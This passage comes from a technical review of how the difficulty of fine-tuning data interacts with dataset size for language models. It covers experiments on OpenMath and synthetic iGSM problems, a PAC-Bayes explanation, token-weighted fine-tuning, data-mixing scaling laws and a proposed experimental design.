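Size alone does not explain the table, however. A third of OpenR1-Math has about 31,000 examples, and a third of OpenMath has about 67,000. If larger sets favor harder data and nothing else differs, OpenMath's best third should be harder than OpenR1-Math's, but OpenMath's easiest third worked best. This is probably because the thirds cover different ranges of difficulty in each dataset. The shortest solutions in OpenMath could be as long as the middle ones in OpenR1-Math. A fair comparison needs the same difficulty boundaries throughout,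 as in the main experiment.

### The main grid

For the main experiment, Liu and colleagues sorted about 3.2 million OpenMath examples into seven ranges by solution length: under 1,000 tokens, 1,000 to 4,000, 4,000 to 6,000, 6,000 to 8,000, 8,000 to 12,000, 12,000 to 16,000 and 16,000 to 20,000. They drew 128,000 examples from each range and took subsets that doubled in size from 1,000 to the full 128,000, which gave 56 training sets. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on these sets for one epoch, using the same learning rate throughout.

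They measured average accuracy on MATH500, AIME 2024 and Minerva Math, a set of university-level quantitative problems, and subtracted the base model's score. To reduce noise, they sampled 4 answers per problem on MATH500, 32 on AIME 2024 and 8 on Minerva Math. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so if each test counts equally, reliably solving one more of them would raise the average by 1.1 points.

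Within each range of solution lengths, accuracy rose with the number of examples and then leveled off, sooner for short solutions than for long ones. With the number of examples fixed, accuracy rose with solution length up to an intermediate range and then fell. This peak moved toward longer solutions as the training set grew.

The best difficulty also depended on the base model. The 7-billion-parameter model benefited from a wider range of solution lengths than the smaller one. Liu and colleagues conclude that the important factor is how hard the data is for the particular model, so a dataset that is too hard for one model may suit another.

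The early leveling-off for easy data may lead researchers to underestimate the value of more data. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) finds that fine-tuning for reasoning seems to depend less on data quantity than large-scale training usually does. Researchers who enlarged only an easy dataset could reach that conclusion even if more hard data would still help.

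### Other difficulty measures, models and subjects

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other measures of difficulty. One was the 1.5-billion-parameter base model's loss on the solution, divided into seven bands from 0.4 to 2.2 nats. The other was the failure rate of a 72-billion-parameter model that could run code while solving the problem, divided into four equal bands.

| Measure | Best band, small training sets | Best band, large training sets |
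|---|---|---|
| Base model's loss | 0.6 to 0.8 nats | 1.2 to 1.4 nats |
| Failure rate | 0 to 25% | 25 to 50% |

The best difficulty rose with dataset size by both measures, but it remained well below the hardest band. Some of the problems with the highest failure rates may have had wrong reference answers, which would make them poor training data at any dataset size.

These checks do not fully separate difficulty from solution length. In OpenMath, problems with longer solutions tend to have higher failure rates, so sorting by failure rate partly sorts by length.

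Liu and colleagues found the same patterns when they trained Llama-3.2-3B on OpenMath, and when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on OpenScience and tested it on MMLU and GPQA. The patterns are therefore not limited to one model family or to mathematics.

### Synthetic problems

Real datasets differ in wording, topic and quality as well as difficulty. To control these differences, Liu and colleagues used iGSM, a program that generates school-style word problems with a chosen number of arithmetic operations. In one problem, a first bag holds 7 calculators, a second holds 8 times as many, and a third holds 22 times as many hole punchers as the first two together hold calculators. The model must find the number of hole punchers. To keep the numbers small, iGSM replaces each result with its remainder after division by 23, so 8 × 7 = 56 becomes 10, 10 + 7 is 17, and 22 × 17 = 374 becomes 6.

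They first trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the format, using 2,000 problems for each number of operations from 2 to 6, or from 2 to 8. They then fine-tuned it for three epochs on problems of a single difficulty and tested it on problems with 2 to 20 operations, averaging the results over three random seeds.

All four patterns from the main grid appeared again, more clearly. The model previously trained on problems with up to 8 operations had a higher optimal difficulty than the one trained on up to 6. It could also be fine-tuned on harder problems before the harm outweighed the benefit.

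Liu and colleagues then looked at each test difficulty separately, for models trained on 5,000 or 10,000 problems with 6, 10 or 14 operations. Training on relatively easy problems improved accuracy on easy test problems but reduced it on harder ones. Training on very hard problems with too little data reduced accuracy at every level, including the level the model trained on. With more data, training on hard problems began to improve accuracy on hard test problems, while training on easy problems still gave limited gains.

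Easy training data does not always have this effect. Yadav and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model on only MATH levels 1 to 3. It scored higher on level 4 than one trained on all five levels, but lower on level 1 (70.9% against 75.8%).

### The generalization and extrapolation gaps

Liu and colleagues explain these results with two gaps. Let R̂ be a model's average loss on its training examples, R_train its expected loss on new examples from the same distribution, and R_test its expected loss on the test distribution. Then

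R_test − R̂ = (R_train − R̂) + (R_test − R_train).

The first bracket is the generalization gap, the extra error on new problems of the same kind as the training problems. The second is the extrapolation gap, the further error because the test problems are of a different kind. For example, if a model has a loss of 0.30 nats on its training problems, 0.40 on new problems of the same difficulty and 0.65 on the test problems, its generalization gap is 0.10 and its extrapolation gap is 0.25.

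On this account, harder training problems widen the generalization gap because the model has more to learn from each set of examples, but they narrow the extrapolation gap because they are closer to the hard part of the test. The best difficulty minimizes the sum of the two gaps. More data shrinks only the generalization gap, so the best difficulty rises with dataset size.

Liu and colleagues report that the training loss had converged in all their experiments, so they do not think unfinished learning explains the results of the models trained on very hard problems. They attribute the drop at every test level to poor generalization, which they say made the model forget what it could do before.

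The best training difficulty also depends on the test. If the test problems took only 2 to 8 operations, the model would have few hard problems to extrapolate to, and easier training data would probably do better. So the results don't identify a solution length or number of operations that is best for every use.

### The PAC-Bayes bound

Liu and colleagues support this explanation with a PAC-Bayes bound, a type of theorem that limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. Such theorems describe a distribution of possible models instead of a single one. Here the distributions represent the randomness in pre-training and fine-tuning. With probability at least 1 − δ,

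R_test ≤ R̂ + C × √[(KL + ln(1/δ) + 2.5 ln n + 8)/(2n − 1)] + C × TV

where R_test and R̂ are now averages over the possible fine-tuned models. The other terms are:

- **n** is the number of training examples.
- **C** is the largest loss that any example can have.
- **δ** is the chance that the bound fails. For δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3.
- **KL** is the divergence between the distribution of fine-tuned weights and the distribution of pre-trained weights. It is zero if fine-tuning leaves the distribution unchanged and grows as fine-tuning moves it further away.
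- **TV** is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no examples in common.

The square-root term limits the generalization gap, and C × TV limits the extrapolation gap. If KL is much larger than the terms added to it, the square root is close to √(KL/(2n)), so quadrupling the number of examples, n, roughly halves it, provided KL stays the same. With KL = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the full square root falls from 0.717 at 1,000 examples to 0.359 at 4,000.

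In this invented example of how the best difficulty could shift, harder data has a larger KL and a smaller TV, and C is 1. The table gives √(KL/(2n)) + TV for three datasets.

| Training examples | Easy (KL = 250, TV = 0.6) | Medium (KL = 1,000, TV = 0.4) | Hard (KL = 4,000, TV = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 1.11 | 1.71 |
| 4,000 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 1.01 |
| 16,000 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
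| 64,000 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

The lowest value is in the easy column at 1,000 examples, the medium column at 4,000 and 16,000, and the hard column at 64,000. A stronger base model may need to change less to learn the same data, which would lower KL and favor harder data at every size.

In the notation of the one-variable scaling law, KL affects the constant A, TV adds to the floor E, and the exponent b is 1/2 at every difficulty. But KL may grow with n, because a model learns more from more examples, and the term containing KL would then shrink more slowly. Zhang and colleagues measured fine-tuning exponents of at most 0.15, so the bound is a poor predictor of how fast loss falls.

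### Proof and interpretation

The proof of the inequality combines a known PAC-Bayes bound for new examples from the training distribution with a bound based on total variation (TV). If a loss always lies between 0 and C, its averages under two distributions differ by at most C × TV. The proof requires independent training examples, a distribution of pre-trained weights that does not depend on those examples, and a maximum loss. Cross-entropy has no maximum, because a model can give the correct token a probability arbitrarily close to zero, so the proof has to assume one.

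The theorem does not prove that harder data increases KL or decreases TV. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this for KL and call their use of the bound "interpretive." They argue that a harder task may require the model to absorb more information beyond what it learned in pre-training. This is plausible, but their experiments measure accuracy rather than KL.

The claim about total variation (TV) fails in the paper's synthetic experiment. The test set has 19 difficulty levels with equal numbers of problems, and each training set has only one level. The training and test distributions therefore share 1/19 of their probability, so TV is 18/19, or about 0.95, whether the training problems have 6, 10 or 14 operations. TV stays the same because it measures only how much the two distributions overlap, not how far apart the rest of their examples are in difficulty.

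Liu and colleagues also give a version of the bound that replaces TV with a KL divergence between the test and training distributions. This version does not help either, because the divergence is infinite when the test contains problems that never occur in training. The real extrapolation gap can still shrink as training problems get harder, but the bound does not explain why, because that would require a measure under which 14 operations are closer to 20 than 6 are.

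Even a correct bound only limits the loss from above. A bound greater than C gives no information, because the loss cannot exceed C. With TV at 0.95, the bound is nearly C before the other two terms are added. The theorem is a useful way to think about the results, but the evidence that the best difficulty shifts comes from the experiments.

### Reducing the weight of unlikely tokens

Difficulty also varies between the tokens of a single solution. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposed dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which multiplies the loss on each token by the probability p that the model currently gives it. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, while DFT raises it in proportion to p × (1 − p). For a token with a probability of 0.01, this factor falls from 0.99 to about 0.01, but for one with a probability of 0.9, it falls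 only from 0.10 to 0.09. DFT therefore mostly ignores tokens to which the model gives a very low probability.

With 100,000 mathematics examples, ordinary fine-tuning raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on five tests from 15.9% to 18.0%, while DFT raised it to 31.6%. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) found that DFT's benefit depends on what the model already knows. A method essentially equivalent to DFT did better than ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics, where models gave the training tokens an average probability of about 0.8. The two methods were about equal on medical questions, where the average was about 0.5. Ordinary fine-tuning did better on puzzles about letters drawn with text characters, where the average was about 0.01.

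Liu and colleagues tested DFT on the synthetic problems. It was less sensitive to difficulty than ordinary fine-tuning and did better when the problems were too hard for the size of the training set. But its gains leveled off sooner, and ordinary fine-tuning overtook it once there was enough data. They explain these results with the same two gaps. In their account, DFT reduces the generalization gap, but ignoring unlikely tokens limits how much it can learn from hard solutions.

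The comparison also used different learning rates, 0.00001 for DFT and 0.00005 for ordinary fine-tuning. A lower learning rate changes the model less, so it could cause some of the reduced forgetting and early leveling-off. Running ordinary fine-tuning at the lower rate would show how much of the difference comes from the token weights.

### Examples, tokens and training time

The ranges in the main grid have equal numbers of examples but very different amounts of text. In the hardest range, 8,000 examples contain at least 128 million tokens, more than all 128,000 examples in the easiest range. Easier data did better in small sets despite having much less text, which strengthens that finding. The finding for large sets is weaker, because harder data may have done better there due to having more text. With equal numbers of tokens, the easier ranges would get more examples, so the best difficulty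 would probably be lower.

*Learning What to Learn* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared difficulty levels at equal numbers of tokens, using GSM8K and two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. A problem counted as easy if the model solved it in more than 75% of 64 attempts, hard if it solved it in fewer than 25%, and medium otherwise. The researchers trained the models on easy, medium, hard or mixed problems, using five dataset sizes from 200,000 to 1 million solution tokens.

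Averaged over the budgets, training only on hard problems gave the smallest improvement in the chance of solving a problem within eight attempts. Training on medium problems first and then hard ones gave the best results, better than a random mixture of all three levels. Hard examples can therefore help a small model if it has learned from easier ones first.

The hard sets had less variety at the larger budgets. There were only 1,988 hard problems for Qwen and 1,185 for Llama, with solutions averaging 243 and 288 tokens. One solution per problem comes to about 480,000 tokens for Qwen and 340,000 for Llama, so He and colleagues filled the larger budgets by reusing problems with newly written solutions. Even the largest budget equals only about 4,000 hard solutions, so the experiment does not test whether hard data becomes the best choice for large sets. It does support the finding that hard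 data is a poor choice for small ones.

Solution length can also have an effect separate from problem difficulty. *Long Is More Important Than Difficult for Training Reasoning Models* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared hard problems with sets of easy questions joined together, using equal numbers of examples and similar solution lengths. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 10.0% after training on the hard problems and 13.3% after training on the joined ones, a difference of one problem in 30. In a second comparison, with pairs of unrelated questions, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 33.3% either way.

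They then trained the larger model on sets of 300 problems of the same difficulty but with different solution lengths. As the length rose from 1,500 to 12,000 tokens, accuracy on MATH500 rose from 87.6% to nearly 93%. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) also reports that choosing mathematics examples by length worked better than choosing them by difficulty alone.

These results conflict with a simple reading of the main grid, in which small sets did best with shorter solutions. The base model in the 300-problem experiment was much larger, which may explain the difference. Long solutions may also be useful in themselves, while small models struggle with the hard problems that usually accompany them. The main grid cannot separate the effects of length and difficulty because it measures difficulty by solution length.

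The effect of dataset size is also hard to isolate, because larger sets meant longer training as well as more varied data. Liu and colleagues trained for one epoch with 64 examples per update, so 1,000 examples gave about 16 updates and 128,000 gave 2,000. Kopiczko and colleagues found that many passes over a few thousand long solutions worked far better than one pass over a much larger set, partly because the models learned to finish their answers. Sixteen updates may be too few to learn this from 16,000-token solutions. If so, small sets of hard data would do better with several epochs. But the synthetic experiments used three epochs and still showed the shift, so the single pass probably doesn't fully explain it.

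Liu and colleagues measured accuracy and did not fit a power law, so their results do not show how difficulty changes A, b and E. But if lower loss always means higher accuracy and each range follows its own power law, the shift in the best range means that difficulty changes b or E, not just A.

### Mixing easy and hard examples

Each training set in the main grid came from a single range, but most real datasets mix several. The PAC-Bayes bound suggests that mixtures could do better. In the synthetic experiment, training on equal parts of 6, 10 and 14 operations would lower TV from 18/19 to 16/19, and training on all 19 levels equally would lower it to 0. Liu and colleagues changed the proportions within a varied dataset in only one experiment, which removed 10% of OpenR1-Math.

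Liao and Melero (2026), in *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter translation model to use the terms prescribed in a glossary. They varied only the share of hard examples, keeping the number of terminology examples at 76,000 and the general training data the same. An example counted as hard if an earlier version of the model missed at least one prescribed term when it translated the text without the glossary.

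| Share of hard examples | Prescribed terms translated correctly |
|---|---|
| 0% | 78.7% |
| 25% | 86.7% |
| 50% | 86.4% |
| Random sample | 88.6% |
| 100% | 89.9% |

The first quarter of hard examples provided 71% of the total gain. The random sample did well because the source already contained many hard examples. Overall translation quality did not decline, and the set with no hard examples had the lowest quality score.

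In this experiment, the model can get an easy example right without looking at the glossary, so the example teaches it little about the skill that the test measures. But an easy problem in a mathematics dataset can still give practice in the steps that harder problems need. Liao and Melero tested only one dataset size, so the experiment does not show whether the best share of hard examples changes as the dataset grows.

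Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, derived a rule for the best mixture in a simplified setting. A model trains on individual facts, each a single step from one state to another, and on chains that combine several steps. The single-step examples cover every fact, but the chains use only some of them. The test measures whether the model can use the remaining facts in a chain.

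A small transformer usually did better with a mixture of single-step examples and chains than with either alone. The best share of single-step examples generally rose as the chains got longer. Huang and colleagues explain that a longer chain uses more of a fixed training budget, leaving less for facts that the chains do not cover. The best share also rose when the chains covered more of the facts. Huang and colleagues derived both trends for a simpler linear model. They also found that the best mixture depended on complexity and coverage in experiments with natural language.

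Their rule covers the length of the chains and the share of facts in them, but not dataset size. It also describes models trained from random weights, whereas a pretrained model may have learned most of the individual facts before fine-tuning. A joint law for fine-tuning would have to include dataset size, difficulty and what the base model has already learned.

### The shift in other settings

Theory supports preferring hard data when data is plentiful. *Hard Way, The Only Way* (2026) proves for linear models that keeping suitably chosen hard examples makes the error fall as 1/P instead of 1/√P, where P is the number of examples. Halving the error then takes twice as much data instead of four times as much. Like the earlier perceptron theory of Sorscher and colleagues, this result concerns simple models without pre-training.

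Liu, Yin and Han (2026), in *Useful to Whom?*, compared training on easy images with training on images chosen to represent the full variety of each category. Easy images were better for small training sets and varied ones for large sets, but the size at which varied images became better depended on the model. It was 57 images per category for a standard network and 85 for a network twice as wide trained on the same images.

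The larger network therefore needed more data before easy images stopped being better, whereas the larger language model in the main grid could make use of harder data. The difference may come from pre-training. The image networks started from random weights, so the wider one had more capacity but no more knowledge, while the larger language model had also learned more before fine-tuning. The varied images were also not necessarily hard, and the result did not hold for a small vision transformer, for which varied images were better at every size tested.

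*PPL-Factory* (2026), a method for selecting fine-tuning data, recommends nearly the reverse of what Liu and colleagues found. It chooses easier examples when a team can keep a large share of its data, and examples of middling difficulty when the team can keep only a small share. According to the paper, a large selection should avoid very hard or noisy outliers, while a small one has no room for examples that teach little. The two recommendations define size differently, and a small share of a huge dataset can still contain many examples. They also start from different data, and if the hardest examples are mostly errors, adding more of them will not make them useful.

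## Why the difficulty mix has been studied less than dataset size

Researchers often use difficulty to choose or order fine-tuning examples, but they rarely vary the proportions of easy and hard examples at several dataset sizes and fit a law to the results. *ScaleDiff* (2025), for example, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on 192,000 difficult problems and on the same number of simple ones. The model averaged 56.6 on three benchmarks with the difficult problems and 53.3 with the simple ones. Training on the full set of 558,000 problems gave 59.2, but that set differed from both subsets in size and difficulty mix, so these results cannot separate the two effects.

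Other studies change only the order of the examples, which leaves the difficulty mix the same. In *Fine-Grained Data Ordering Improves Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) presented examples from easy to hard in the first epoch and in random order in the second. Compared with training on the same examples in random order throughout, this raised the average score on mathematics and code by 1.6 to 4.3 points for four models.

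### Partial exceptions

The closest thing to a scaling law for the difficulty mix comes from reinforcement learning. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on artificial logic problems and counted the training steps needed to reach 90% accuracy. The number of steps grew as a power of the proof depth, which is the number of inference steps in the longest chain. The exponent was 1.33 for a curriculum that orders problems by difficulty, 1.70 for a uniform mix of depths, and 2.36 for difficult problems alone. Doubling the depth multiplies the training steps by about 2.5, 3.2 and 5.1, respectively. The training distribution clearly changes the exponent for problem depth, but this is not an exponent for dataset size, and the problem generator can supply unlimited data.

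In *Learning from Less*, Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026) varied both the difficulty mix and the size of the dataset, also with reinforcement learning. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 100, 200 or 500 problems, either all easy or divided equally between easy, medium and hard. The mixed sets were up to five times as sample-efficient as the easy ones. Bauer and colleagues did not fit a scaling law, and they warn against attributing the gain to any single property because the problems also differed in other ways, such as the size of a graph or the type of operation.

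*IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) compared three difficulty mixes over a range of compute budgets. Training only on problems that the model never solved in 128 attempts made it worse at easier ones. Replacing half of the hard problems with easy ones largely prevented this, with little loss of accuracy on the hard ones. Adding very easy problems did not help.

In pre-training, Huang and colleagues mixed general mathematical web text with either the easy or the hard half of a set of worked solutions, with the same number of tokens in each half. The best ratio of web text to worked solutions was higher for the hard half, but they tested only three ratios and one model size.

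The closest studies in supervised fine-tuning did not vary both dataset size and the mix of easy and hard examples. Liu and colleagues (2026) varied size and difficulty but kept each training set within one difficulty range, while Liao and Melero varied the share of hard examples at only one dataset size. None of these studies fitted a formula that predicts fine-tuning loss from both dataset size and the proportions of easy and hard examples.

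### A constant mix by design

One explanation is that scaling studies draw random subsets, which keep the difficulty mix roughly constant as the dataset grows. Even Liu and colleagues drew random subsets within each difficulty range.

Bauer and colleagues note that the pre-training laws of Kaplan and Hoffmann do not address how difficulty is distributed under a fixed budget. Similarly, Wang and colleagues note that most scaling studies in reinforcement learning vary the amount of data but have little control over each problem's complexity.

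Researchers can separate "data" into variables when they can count each one. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this for models that act through software tools. For an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and code, the exponent was 0.41 for the number of training environments, 0.26 for the number of tasks and 0.11 for the number of attempts per task. The paper left open which tasks to present at each stage of training, a choice that would involve their difficulty.

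The habit of random sampling may have led researchers to neglect difficulty, though this is only an inference. The habit does explain why many scaling results contain almost no information about difficulty.

### Disagreement between measures

Dataset size has natural units, but difficulty has no agreed scale. Kordi and colleagues compared several common measures of difficulty with the scores they obtained from item response theory. The table shows the rank correlations.

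| Measure compared with the model-based score | Dataset | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | MATH | 0.56 |
| Number of reasoning steps | GSM8K | 0.49 |
| Number of reasoning steps | MATH | −0.08 |
| Answer length | MuSR | −0.13 |
| Answer length | IFEval | −0.14 |
| Answer length | GPQA-Extended | −0.17 |
| Answer length | MMLU-Pro | −0.28 |

Human judgments did little better. On ARC, school grades and expert ratings had only weak positive correlations with the model-based scores.

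Solution length and failure rate agree better in the OpenMath data that Liu and colleagues used. Loss gave the same overall trend as those two measures in their experiments, but measures can share a trend and still rank individual problems differently. It is not yet known how closely the ranking by loss matches the rankings by the other two.

Unlike dataset size, difficulty also depends on the model, but a common scale is still possible. Kordi and colleagues tested their difficulty scores on Qwen3 models that they had not used to produce the scores, and accuracy still fell as the scores rose. The order of difficulty may therefore be largely the same across models, even though some models can answer harder questions than others. In item response theory, the natural variable for a scaling law would be the gap between a question's difficulty and the base model's ability.

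Difficulty scores are easiest to get for benchmarks that have already been run on thousands of models. For new problems, Bauer and colleagues ran ten models once on each problem, which takes a manageable amount of compute but gives only eleven possible scores.

### Length, noise and loss floors

Hard examples tend to be longer than easy ones. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports on two sets of about 102,000 examples each. The hard solutions averaged 8,532 tokens and 13 logical steps, while the easy ones averaged 2,253 tokens and 10 steps. The hard set contains as much text as about 386,000 easy examples, so a comparison can match the number of examples or the amount of text, but not both.

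Huang and colleagues had the same problem. Solutions in their dataset averaged 258 tokens at difficulty level 1 and 680 at level 9, so they split the data by difficulty so that each half had the same amount of text.

Hard examples may also contain more errors, because the people or models that write the answers are more likely to make mistakes on them. Hard and easy examples may also come from different sources, such as competitions for the hard ones and textbooks for the easy ones. Both problems are plausible, but their size varies between datasets, and few difficulty studies measure them.

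Each difficulty level may also have its own loss floor, which would make mixes harder to compare. *Meta-Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that changes to the data that destroy information can raise the floor. Differences in difficulty could have a similar effect, though this is an inference. Suppose easy and hard solutions are the same length and have floors of 0.3 and 0.9 nats. If a team tests each model on its own training mix, the floor is 0.42 nats with 20% hard examples and 0.78 with 80%. The harder mix would look worse even if it produced a model that was better on both easy and hard examples.

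### The number of runs

Every additional variable multiplies the number of training runs. A curve with five dataset sizes and three random seeds per size takes 15 runs. Testing six difficulty mixes raises this to 90, and repeating the experiment on three base models raises it to 270. Running everything again with fixed numbers of tokens instead of examples brings the total to 540.

However, these runs can be small. If the dataset size doubles at each step from 2,000 to 32,000 examples, the first 270 runs would process about 3.3 million examples in total at one epoch each, compared with about 3.6 million across the two models in Liu and colleagues' main grid.

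Researchers also spend similar amounts of compute on studying mixtures of subjects. *Chameleon* (2025) estimates the compute needed for an earlier mixing law from four model sizes and 20 mixtures, or 80 combinations. The compute required has probably discouraged work on difficulty, but it cannot be the whole explanation. The availability of subject labels more likely explains why there are laws for subject mixes but not for difficulty mixes.

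### Laws for mixing domains

In this literature, a domain is a group of data with a common source or topic, as in *Olmix* (2026). A team usually knows which examples are code and which are mathematics, so it can change their proportions without first agreeing on a measure.

*Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* fitted a law of this kind to fine-tuning. For each domain i, the validation loss is

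L_i = C_i × [N_i + k_i × (N − N_i)^(a_i)]^(−b_i) + E_i

where N_i is the number of training tokens from that domain and N is the total. The term with k_i converts text from the other domains into an equivalent amount of text from domain i. The rest is the one-variable law with a floor.

The researchers fitted it using 13 training runs. The first used 660,000 tokens each of general instructions, mathematics and code, and each of the others changed one domain to a third, half, double or triple that amount. These are the constants for Llama-3.2-3B.

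| Domain | C | k | a | b | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 1.156 | 0.195 | 0.529 | 0.051 | 1.097 |
| Mathematics | 0.751 | 0.040 | 0.447 | 0.043 | 1.493 |
| Code | 0.982 | 0.124 | 0.524 | 0.044 | 1.268 |

Once the law is fitted, an optimizer finds the proportions that minimize the sum of the three losses for a given budget. The test compared these proportions with a search over 21 mixes, using four models and budgets of 5, 20 and 200 million tokens. On average, perplexity was 0.66% higher than with the best mix in the search, a difference of about 0.007 nats in loss.

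The test was not very demanding, because the choice of mix mattered little. With the constants above and 20 million tokens, the best mix is about 41% instructions, 26% mathematics and 33% code. The law predicts that equal shares would raise the sum of the three losses by only about 0.001 nats.

The constants also give little information about transfer between domains. The team held the amount of other data fixed while varying one domain, so the fit could not separate k from a. With 1.32 million tokens from the other two domains, the transfer term is equivalent to about 340 tokens for instructions and 22 for mathematics, compared with 660,000 tokens of each domain's own data. The fitted law is therefore almost the same as three separate curves, one for each domain, even though extra instruction data also lowered perplexity on mathematics and code in the experiments.

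A second test used Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning collection, divided into six skills. For Llama-3.1-8B, average perplexity was 2.150 with the optimized mix, 2.162 with the original proportions and 2.817 with equal numbers of tokens per skill. The mix clearly mattered more here, but the law improved only slightly on the proportions the collection's creators had chosen.

### Interactions with size and quality

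Liu and colleagues found that the best difficulty rises with dataset size, so a scaling law for difficulty would have to let the best mix change with the amount of data. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) compares two forms of law that differ on this point. In the additive form, the mix has its own term, separate from the terms for model size and data, so the best mix is the same at every scale. In the joint form, the mix also changes the size and data terms, and the prediction error was often considerably lower than with the additive form.

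Later work gives more reasons to expect such interactions. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) predicted loss more accurately by letting the effect of the mixture depend on model size. Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, extended the theory that models learn separate skills in order of frequency. In their account, specialized skills from different domains compete for a model's limited capacity, and the best mixture gives more weight to domains that are harder to learn because loss on those domains falls more slowly as data is added.

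How fast each part of a mixture grows can also affect the scaling law. *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* (2026) trained small language models on text from Stack Exchange, the target domain, and text from other sources. For each tenfold increase in the target data, the other data grew by a factor of about 6, 18 or 56. Only the middle rate gave a visibly better scaling law than either dataset alone. A difficulty experiment that keeps the proportions constant could therefore miss an improvement that appears when the share of hard examples grows with the dataset.

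The closest precedent for difficulty is a law for data quality, which also has no natural categories. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, scored web documents with two quality classifiers and divided them into six buckets. Their formula adds up the information that a model gains from each bucket d:

info = Σ f_d × M_d × log K × (1 − e^(−λR_d/log K))

M_d is the number of distinct tokens from the bucket, R_d is the average number of times the model sees each one, and K is the total number of training tokens. The fitted value f_d is the information per token, and λ depends on model size. Loss then follows a single power law, 3.74 × info^(−0.044).

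Researchers fitted the InfoLaw formula to 27 runs with models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. It predicted the loss of new mixtures and of models with up to 7 billion parameters with an average error of 0.15%. This shows that researchers can turn a continuous score into buckets and fit an accurate mixing law. But the formula requires better buckets to have more information per token, whatever the dataset size. Difficulty has no such fixed order, because the most useful level depends on the dataset size and the model.

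### Difficulty levels as domains

A team could sort its examples into five difficulty levels and treat each level as a domain, and the existing formulas and fitting methods would then apply directly. Easy problems might also help with hard ones. General instructions had a similar effect in a medical test of the 2025 fine-tuning law, where training on a mix of 68% general instructions and 32% medical questions gave slightly better results on medical questions than training on medical data alone.

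The analogy is imperfect because the fine-tuning law treats all data from other domains as equally useful, while Kordi and colleagues found that training on one difficulty level helps most at nearby levels. Level-4 examples should therefore improve performance on level-5 problems more than level-1 examples do. With five levels, accounting for this takes 20 transfer constants, one for each ordered pair of levels.

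If its constants are positive, the formula also cannot represent data that hurts performance, because adding data from any domain always lowers the predicted loss. Liu and colleagues, however, found that training on easy problems can reduce accuracy on hard ones.

Dai and Zheng assume that domains share basic skills and differ in their rare, specialized ones. This assumption usually fits subjects better than difficulty levels, because a hard mathematics problem often requires most of the skills in an easier problem plus a few more. Their method tolerated up to 40% random overlap among the specialized skills in synthetic data, but difficulty levels are closer to being nested than to overlapping at random.

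The categories in a data mix may also change as the model learns. In *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models* (2026), the gradients from web pages, books and scientific papers formed separate clusters at the start of training but later overlapped. Difficulty levels based on a model's failures are likely to shift even more, since training is meant to reduce those failures. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) cites evidence that the gradients from easy and hard problems interfere with each other in reinforcement learning. Separate scaling curves for each difficulty level may therefore not predict the results of training on a mixture.

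Treating difficulty levels as domains is still a reasonable first approximation. It requires transfer constants that depend on the distance between levels and can be negative, and these must be estimated from experiments with mixed training sets.

### An adequate experiment

An experiment could start with mathematics problems whose answers several strong models agree on. One reference model would attempt each problem many times, and the researchers would sort the problems into five levels by failure rate. They would balance topics and sources across the levels and have a single model write all the solutions. These steps would reduce the differences in accuracy and style that usually accompany difficulty.

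The table gives six possible mixes, with the percentage of examples at each failure rate.

| Mix | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single level | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Narrow | 0 | 33 | 33 | 33 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| Even | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| Extremes | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Easier | 33 | 33 | 33 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.16 |
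| Harder | 0 | 0 | 33 | 33 | 33 | 0.7 | 0.16 |

The first four mixes have the same mean difficulty but different spreads. The narrow, easier and harder mixes have the same spread but different means. If the first four gave equal losses at every dataset size, a scaling law might need only the mean difficulty. If their losses differed, one number could not summarize a change in the share of hard examples.

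Each mix would need at least five dataset sizes, such as 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 examples. A separate set of runs would fix the number of solution tokens at levels from 8 million to 128 million and let the number of examples vary. A mix that did better in both sets of runs would be better for reasons other than having more text or more problems. Researchers would also have to tune the learning rate and number of epochs for both the smallest and largest datasets, so that the settings do not favor large datasets.

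A study would need at least three base models, two of different sizes from one family and one from another. Researchers would train all three on the same datasets and measure how often each one fails on the problems. If results matched better across models when difficulty was defined by each model's own failure rate, this relative difficulty would be the right variable for the scaling law.

The test should contain about 1,000 new problems at each difficulty level and stay the same for every run. The researchers would report loss and accuracy separately for each level. They could then fit three versions of the one-variable law to each test level and base model. Only A depends on the mix in the first version, A and b do in the second, and A and E do in the third. Six mixes and five sizes give 30 average losses to fit. The first version has eight constants (six values of A, one b and one E),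 and the other two have 13 each.

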